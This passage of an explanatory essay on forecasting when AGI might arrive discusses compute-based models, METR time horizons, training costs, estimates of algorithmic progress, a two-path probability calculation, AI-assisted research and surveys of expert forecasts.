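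The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was mostly a wrapper for the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this objection was wrong about chips but broadly right, because a complicated forecast did depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers. He also thinks the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared so far. But Yudkowsky's argument for a date before 2050 looks good today. He reasoned that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find something faster first.

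### Two ways without the brain

Epoch AI's "direct approach", from 2023, bases its forecast on the scaling law instead of biology. It estimates how much training a language model would need before a judge could no longer tell its writing from a person's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that could write papers indistinguishable from a scientist's could presumably do much of a scientist's work.

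Chinchilla's loss, for example, exceeded that of a perfect predictor by about 0.25 per token. A perfect judge who requires odds of 100 to 1 needs 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100), and so could distinguish Chinchilla's text from human text after about 19 tokens. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, a model would need an excess loss of only 0.00046, which would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP under the original fit of the scaling law. If the judge needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same odds, the requirement would fall to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

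The method is better at suggesting an upper limit than a likely value, because human judges are much less discerning than a perfect judge and a model can be useful without imitating perfectly. It also relies on the scaling law holding many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a further share of the tasks people do, and that some of the extra output goes into more chips and research. Ege Erdil, one of its developers, explains in Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?* that the default requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation leads to a timeline of 10 to 15 years. He presents the model as a way to show people what their own beliefs imply, not as a prediction. Someone may hold several moderate views about chips, research and investment without noticing how short a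 timeline they produce together.

The choice of 10³⁶ still relies on biology. Erdil doubts that the requirement is much above 10⁴⁰ FLOP, because evolution produced human brains with a comparable amount of computation and was probably less efficient than machine learning. He adds that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and real-world experience, which developers cannot buy.

### Measuring what models can do

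Forecasters cannot observe how much computation general intelligence needs until somebody builds it, so many now extrapolate directly from the capabilities they observe in each new model. These trends reflect gains from any source, including those from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which an estimate of pretraining compute misses.

The most widely used trend comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

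| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one by Anthropic in June, are around four months.

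The forecast depends a good deal on the assumed doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. At 89 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon 11 months after Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling it would take 15 months, and at 196 days about two years.

METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the most capable models reliably, so the trend has become hardest to measure at the task lengths that matter most. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set, because a model that solves nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

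METR's horizon, the length of task that a trained model can finish, also differs from Cotra's, which is the length of experience that gives one useful lesson in training. Alexander argues that METR's results have ruled out the shortest of Cotra's horizons as a route to general intelligence. The results can't do that by themselves, because a model trained mostly on short lessons may still learn to do long tasks. LLMs that began by predicting one token at a time now complete tasks that take people hours.

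METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model can do well on even the longest ones without learning on the job. A rising time horizon therefore need not mean that every limit of deep learning is disappearing.

METR (2026) calls the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index lagging measures because they show progress only after a model has the ability. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and GPT-6 Astra leads it with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. No score on the index marks general intelligence, so anyone who extrapolates the index to forecast when AI will reach general intelligence has to choose a threshold first.

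### Succeeding half the time

Marcus objects to the 50% success threshold. A system that fails half the time is no substitute for a competent worker unless someone can easily check its output.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a mistake in every minute of a task and never recovers from one. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time at tasks of 14 minutes.

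The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% one, but requiring it would delay the forecast by only about two years if both horizons grow at the same rate. A factor of 69 is about six doublings, at four months each. There is some evidence that the rates match, at least up to 80% reliability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well, because that would take hundreds of tasks of each length, and a few rare kinds of failure could make the delay longer than two years.

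### Chips, power and money

All of these forecasts assume that something keeps growing. Warnings that it would stop have a mixed record. Bergal noted in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* (2020) that the computation in the largest training runs had grown about 11.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2018. The largest run of 2018 had cost around $10 million, so extra spending alone could maintain that rate only until 2022, when one run would cost 1% of American GDP. She expected growth to slow, and it did, to about 3.6-fold a year by the figures in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective. That is slower than the fivefold growth in the example above, but the models kept improving quickly.

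We can estimate the equipment needed for the earlier example of 10³⁰ FLOP. Suppose the final training run lasts 100 days and uses chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, cost $30,000 and draw one kilowatt, including cooling. These round numbers are fairly generous to current hardware.

| | Computation grows fivefold a year | Algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait after Grok 4 | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |
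| Actual FLOP in the final run | 10³⁰ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips | 116 million | 5.3 million |
| Power | 116 gigawatts | 5.3 gigawatts |
| Cost of chips | $3.5 trillion | $160 billion |

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. The run in the first column needs more than 120 times that much power, or roughly a quarter of average US electricity use. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, and the run's chips would cost nearly five times that. Even with a fivefold improvement in chips, the run would need 23 gigawatts.

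The second column looks demanding but possible. It needs less than six times the power of Colossus 2, and developers could keep using the chips afterwards. Algorithmic progress brings the date forward by two years, and without it 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030 is hardly credible.

Erdil expects the growth of computation to slow by about 2030 unless AI has transformed the economy by then, because training runs will have become too expensive to keep multiplying in size. Construction also takes time, and a company that pays twice as much for a power station or a chip factory may not get it much sooner. Higher revenue could prolong the growth, but Erdil considered the $100 billion a year that OpenAI forecast by 2029 far too little for AI to fund its own expansion at the speed GATE describes. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's recurring revenue was already close to $70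 billion a year, so the forecast may have been too low.

If computation grows more slowly, algorithms might also improve more slowly. Erdil points out that the current rate of algorithmic improvement, about threefold a year, cannot have lasted for long. If it had held since the 1980s, finding the brain's algorithm then would have taken more computation than all of evolution. The fast progress coincides with the years when developers were rapidly buying more chips, so researchers may have found better algorithms because they had enough computation to run more experiments. In that case the two growth rates in the example are not independent, and any general intelligence that still needed several more powers of ten in 2030 could take much longer than either column suggests.

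## Forecasting when a breakthrough may be needed

A forecast based on computing power can treat better algorithms as a growth rate, such as the threefold yearly gain in the 10³⁰ FLOP example, but it can't account for an idea that nobody has had yet. Forecasters who think general intelligence needs such an idea have to estimate when somebody will find it, and whether more computing power will help them find it sooner.

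### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set that level at the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They found that the computation needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months, and Cotra relied on this finding. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

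For language, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on the same samples of text. They started from Chinchilla's scaling law and replaced the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D* with "effective" values that grow with the year of release, *Y*:

effective *N* = *N* × exp[*g* × (*Y* − *Y*₀)]

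effective *D* = *D* × exp[*h* × (*Y* − *Y*₀)]

*Y*₀ is a reference year, and *g* and *h* are the rates to be fitted. If *g* were 0.5, for example, a model released two years later would perform as if it had 2.7 times as many weights. The fitted rates implied that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. Ho and colleagues still found that growth in actual computation had contributed more to the improvement of language models than better algorithms had.

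### Why the estimates disagree

Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability score, and its main method estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score fell 6-fold a year. As a check, the paper compared individual models with older ones they matched using less computation. These reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

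MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, it fits a line through each model that reached that level with less computation than any before it. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction per year, while an average using the author's own weights gives about 60-fold. The two estimates differ only in how they combine the same lines.

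In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, collects these estimates and adds his own.

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall guess | All training, mostly pretraining in practice | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
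| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because there is little data, and estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The 2024 study also assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption might have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

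Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, also raises the estimates. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the large model's abilities and used 3% of the computation. Studies usually count only the computation spent on the small model. That is reasonable for estimating how little computation a competitor needs to catch up, but distillation can't produce an ability that no large model has.

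*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources, including Amodei, that agree on algorithmic progress of about three- or fourfold a year. Because their ranges are so wide, the agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

### Cheaper is not the same as new

All of these figures describe the decline in the computation needed for something that models can already do. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. An old network can reach an easy target just by getting bigger, so better algorithms seem to matter little. For a hard target, the old network might need an arbitrarily large amount of computation, so algorithms seem to explain almost everything. If no amount would be enough, the reduction in computation has no finite value.

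GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the 29 months between their releases, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell about 14-fold if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about 260-fold if they improved tenfold a year. Neither rate indicates when the memory score will rise. Anyone who forecasts general intelligence from the efficiency trend is also assuming that the missing abilities will appear as efficiency improves.

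### A few ideas that need large computers

That assumption is more plausible if larger computers help researchers find new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training small transformers without certain modern components and measuring how much more computation the models needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures predicted that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, the leading recurrent network before transformers, but the measured figure was 7.9.

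They then compared the designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Most of the other changes gave the same saving at every size. Extending these trends to a typical large training run of 2023 gave the following estimates.

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Using more text and fewer weights, as Chinchilla did | 3.7-fold |
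| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year since 2012. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by a factor of just 20, less than Moore's law would have provided.

A trend in efficiency can therefore continue without any new ideas. Suppose developers keep training one design, a transformer with mixture of experts, on ever more computation. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

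The main weakness of this work is its extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less computation than the training runs they are meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on the quality of training data, which the researcher Beren Millidge considers the main source of "algorithmic" progress. Anson Ho notes that models improved in the year before his article even though training computation grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by ideas that need scale.

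If the finding holds, better hardware also helps researchers find breakthroughs. An idea that helps only in large models looks unimpressive in a small test, so researchers with small computers may discard it. Ho suggests that training on human feedback, and training models to reason, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* takes Erdil's point about affordable experiments further, arguing that most clever innovations would never have happened if computation had stayed expensive.

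*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for ideas that work on small computers. The history of transformers can't settle this, since computing power grew throughout it.

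### A forecast with two paths

A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by estimating them separately. The inputs here are illustrative, not anyone's measured probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough, and that if they are, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within five years. There is then a 60% chance that AGI needs a breakthrough, which we can suppose has a 5% chance of arriving each year and leads to AGI at once. The chance of AGI within five years is

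0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.28 + 0.14 = 0.42

Two-thirds of this 42% comes from current methods, even though the forecaster thinks they are probably not enough.

If five years pass without AGI, the forecaster should have less confidence in current methods. The chance that they are enough but have not got there yet is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The chance that AGI needs a breakthrough and nobody has made it is 0.6 × 0.95⁵ = 0.46. Belief in current methods therefore falls to

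0.12 / (0.12 + 0.46) = 0.21

At the same rates as before, the chance of AGI in the following five years would be 32%. So someone can reasonably expect AGI soon and also expect a longer wait if it doesn't arrive soon.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| AI researchers double the rate of breakthroughs to 10% a year | 53% |
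| A breakthrough takes two years to develop into AGI | 37% |
| AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other | 29% |
| Current methods have only a 15% chance of being enough | 30% |

The last row uses the middle of the range that Gleave gave in 2019 for small variants of current techniques.

The calculation treats the two paths as more separate than they are. If LLMs keep improving, they may help people find the missing idea even if they never become AGI themselves. The line between a breakthrough and a good modification is also vague. Training models to reason used known techniques, yet it changed models' abilities more than most new architectures have.

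### Where the yearly rate could come from

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors" estimates a rate without examining the technology. It treats each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI, and lowers the chance a little after each failure. If the first trial had a probability *p* of success, then after *n* failures the next one has

1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

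Davidson's central value for *p* was 1/300, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. He began counting in 1956, when AI became a field. After 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.3%. Other versions of his model count research effort or computation as the trials, which gives higher figures because both have grown quickly. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or roughly 0.5% a year.

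The illustrative 5% is ten times that rate, and replacing it with 0.5% lowers the two-path forecast from 42% to 29%. Anyone who uses a rate as high as 5% needs evidence about the state of the field, because the fact that people have been trying since 1956 doesn't alone support it.

One could get to 5% by counting major ideas. Since 2012, deep learning has had perhaps two changes as large as the transformer and the reasoning model, or about one every seven years. If each new change had a one-in-three chance of being what AGI needs, the chance of the needed breakthrough arriving would be about 5% a year. The frequency and the one-in-three chance are both guesses, but they are easier to argue about than the 5% alone.

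Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, and forecasts depend heavily on which it is. If the chance of a breakthrough is 5% a year, the chance of at least one within five years is 23%, but the chance of two in succession is only 2%. At 30% a year, the chance of two rises to 47%. So a forecaster can agree with Hassabis about what is missing and still expect AGI soon, as long as large laboratories are good at finding breakthroughs.

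Ord's figures for reinforcement learning and the slowdown in computation that Erdil expects are reasons to lower the 70% for current methods. In 2025 Erdil said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI to be able to do all remote work by around 2045. If new ideas depend on scale, the slowdown would also lower the rate of breakthroughs, so both parts of the forecast would fall.

### A breakthrough that needs little hardware

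Byrnes, whose brain-like design is one of the proposed successors, expects almost the opposite. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he argues that LLMs will not reach general intelligence and that a different paradigm will, using surprisingly little computation. He argues that a small group could develop it while most of the industry worked on something else.

The new algorithm would then benefit from a hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists when somebody discovers how to use it. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain implies that a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, could do that much computation in 12 days, and would cost $30 million at $30,000 each. One such chip could then run the trained system at about the speed of a human brain, so a data centre with 100,000 chips could run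 100,000 copies.

The longer the search took, the larger the overhang would be, because companies would keep buying chips in the meantime. Trends in LLM performance would give no warning. In the two-path calculation, Byrnes puts nearly all the probability on a breakthrough and allows almost no delay between the idea and its full effect.

Gundlach and colleagues' results are some evidence against his view. The transformer had a modest advantage in small models, and developers didn't learn how to divide their computation between model size and training text until Chinchilla, five years after the transformer was introduced. A successor that followed that pattern would arrive gradually and need large computers.

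Byrnes can answer that the brain is proof that an efficient algorithm exists. But the 10²⁴ figure is only a rough guess at the compute needed for one successful run, and it leaves out the failed experiments needed to find out how to do it.

### Whether AI can speed up the search

In the AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the pace of research depends on the AI systems that research has already produced. As these systems take over programming and then get better at choosing experiments, each year of research yields more. In the two-path forecast, that would raise the 5% over time.

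AI companies make the strongest claims for such an effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

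The research decisions are the most relevant to breakthroughs, because choosing what to try is closer to having an idea than writing code is. Lines of code and computation mostly measure how much the companies use the models. Staff estimates are also unreliable. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller gains, of 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large the gains would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research that improves algorithms. Progress accelerates if

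*r* × *s* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have recently grown about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. *s* is the gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The condition holds if *s* is at least 15%.

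Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold between the two releases, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. With Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. If productivity only doubled, the gain per point was about 4%, which falls short either way. These figures are not enough to tell whether the acceleration has begun.

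An acceleration might also leave out the work that matters most here. If AI could optimize the processes behind only half the cost of training, making that half 100 times cheaper would cut the total by only about 50%. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup.

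Cunningham and colleagues think AI could likewise become very good at improving benchmark scores while remaining weaker at major breakthroughs, such as a way to learn efficiently in new environments. They acknowledge that a system built for narrow optimization might find such a method by accident. The doubling from 5% to 10% in the two-path forecast depends on AI helping with this kind of discovery, which most of the productivity figures don't measure.

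Experiments may be another bottleneck. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other work. A thousand AI researchers would still have to share the computers needed to test their ideas. Ho thinks this makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but he doesn't rule it out, because AI might also create better training data.

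### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that bears more directly on fundamental research. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of the company's models after pretraining, measured on internal code they had not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

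The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so most of the improvement in those years must have come from reasoning and other later training. From GPT-5.3 onward, the score fell steeply.

Pachocki says that when a model reached about 0.76, it began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. He thinks a similarly rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. He reasons that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and a capable model might find many of them at once. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. This difference matters because a model can often check a proof by thinking harder,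 but it has to train an architecture at large scale to find out how it behaves there.

The recent fall in perplexity is weak evidence that AI is already producing such advances. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Thezvi also reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement, and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected it. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on the same test, close to the score of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so other developers can at least reproduce the measurement.

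Even a real surge of progress in pretraining might not supply what is missing. Reasoning transformed what models can do but barely shows up in perplexity, and the same could be true of a method for learning after release.

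## What experts expect and how their earlier judgements fared

The forecasts in the last section depended on guesses about whether current methods are enough and how often breakthroughs come. AI researchers disagree widely about these questions, and some of their earlier judgements are now old enough to check.

### How the same evidence divides people

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning as a route to human-level AI. She defined this as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant work, whatever it costs to run. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and most of the rest were philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists or mathematicians. She asked them what deep learning might never be able to do, rather than when human-level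 AI might arrive. Her 2021 study lists 40 limitations they named.

All 25 experts thought deep learning was useful. Cremer looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both raised to support opposite conclusions, and found five.

| Issue | Open question |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do networks form abstract representations effectively? |
| Generalization | Is the way networks handle new examples a reason for optimism? |
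| Explanatory models | Can deep learning build compact causal models of the world, and does it need to? |
| Emergence of planning | Will long-term planning appear if the training environment is complex enough? |
| Intervention | Must a system learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support that? |

Optimists were impressed that trained networks did well on unseen test examples, and credited this to the networks' ability to find useful representations without human knowledge of the subject. Pessimists attributed the same successes to well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, which many important tasks lack. When networks lacked a skill such as grammar, pessimists inferred that the field was missing an insight. Optimists thought that deep learning would acquire the skill or that intelligence didn't require it. One optimist said existing techniques would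 certainly work with as much computation as evolution had used. A pessimist could agree and still consider the approach hopeless, because nobody can afford that much computation.

The details of both sides' arguments have held up poorly. One of the 40 limitations was that deep learning was poor at building and taking apart sentences by the rules of grammar, but LLMs now do this routinely. A pessimist felt that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", partly because it needed labelled data, but LLM pretraining uses unlabelled text. An optimist expected a mixture of convolution and attention, applied to graphs and trained on code from GitHub, to lead to superintelligence. Code did prove valuable as training data, but developers used ordinary transformers and have not reached superintelligence.

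Cremer's five questions have lasted better. The evidence on planning has changed the most, since GPT-6 Astra can plan its way through unfamiliar games. Researchers still disagree about how well neural networks form abstractions.

### Surveys of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students (AAAI, 2025). Most respondents (67%) worked or studied mainly at universities, and 19% at companies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

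Many of these researchers expected symbolic methods to fill the gap. Of those who answered questions on reasoning, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. That is only about 160 people, because respondents chose their topics and slightly more than 55% chose reasoning. Later that year, general reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard in the Mathematical Olympiad without a symbolic proof checker, which counts against the majority view, at least in mathematics.

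The 76% figure is harder to check because "current AI approaches" is vague. The first reasoning models were only months old at the time, and some respondents may have counted them as a current approach while others did not. The figure shows widespread doubt about scaling, but it is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers about dates. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the fourth round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

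The survey asked some participants when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every occupation could be fully automated.

| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the dates in the two columns should be nearly the same. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers don't give a consistent date. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

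The change over time is perhaps more informative than either date. In 2016 the median forecast for machines that could do every task was 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. Individual forecasts also varied widely. In the 2016 round, some researchers were confident that such machines would arrive within a decade, while others gave them only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of the century.

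### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their record of good forecasts is mostly in geopolitics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If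 that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. An expert who held exactly these median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and would reach 50% only around 2057.

The question was also about what panelists would agree on, which is not quite the same as what will happen. The institute had to correct an earlier report for this reason, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched events. An expert could expect that while giving the scenario almost no chance, because some colleagues would judge the evidence differently.

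Forecasts on Metaculus, where anyone can make them, are much earlier. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as the latter, a system must pass a set of tests, including holding a long conversation that judges cannot tell from one with a person, and assembling a model car. These tests are demanding, but a system could pass them without beating top professionals in every office job.

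At the end of 2024, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was about 2031. The median has since moved later by well over a year, and the expected wait has stayed at roughly six years.

### Doubting the methods and expecting AGI soon

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had contributed to AI papers. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years, so some respondents must have thought both that a breakthrough was necessary and that AGI was already here or at most five years away.

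In total, 66% thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought a breakthrough was necessary. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18.4% (66 + 52.4 − 100), or 19 of the 103 researchers, must have held both views. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field. The two views can be consistent, though. In the previous section's two-path calculation, a forecaster who thought current methods were probably not enough still gave AGI a 42% chance within five years, partly because somebody might find the missing idea.

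Expectations also depend on what people think developers will do. Scaling alone may not be enough, but developers may not be relying on it alone. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). He runs a laboratory that is looking for the additions he thinks they need, so he can doubt current models and still expect progress.

Conversely, someone could believe that deep learning needs no new ideas but requires 10³⁶ FLOP or more, and therefore expect a long wait. The 76% in the AAAI survey and the 2042 date from AI Impacts do not contradict each other.

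### Predictions of a stall

Marcus is the best-known sceptic with a long public record. The Next Web's article on his 2018 critique, *That's not how any of this works*, discusses his warning that excessive hype might bring on an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. No winter followed, and investment grew enormously. The article also claims that he wanted researchers to abandon deep learning. His paper explicitly rejected that idea, but he had invited the reading by writing on Twitter in September 2017 that "we need to start over".

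In March 2022, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 under a definition of AGI that Marcus helped write in 2025, so progress had not stopped. Some of his specific complaints have held up better. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and models still make mistakes that are hard to predict.

A group of experts made a more cautious version of the same prediction in *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford. They wrote that deep learning's recent dominance "may be coming to an end" and expected researchers to combine general learning methods with more specialized, hand-coded ones. Five years later, deep networks are at the centre of every leading general-purpose system. The report also gave transformers for language and convolutional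 networks for vision as an example of choosing the right design for each job, but transformers have since become common in vision too. The report was more accurate about complete systems, since developers now surround their networks with tools and hand-written software.

### Predictions of imminent success

People who expected rapid progress have an equally poor record of predicting dates. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* cites repeated claims that AI would soon make various professions obsolete and that self-driving cars were imminent.

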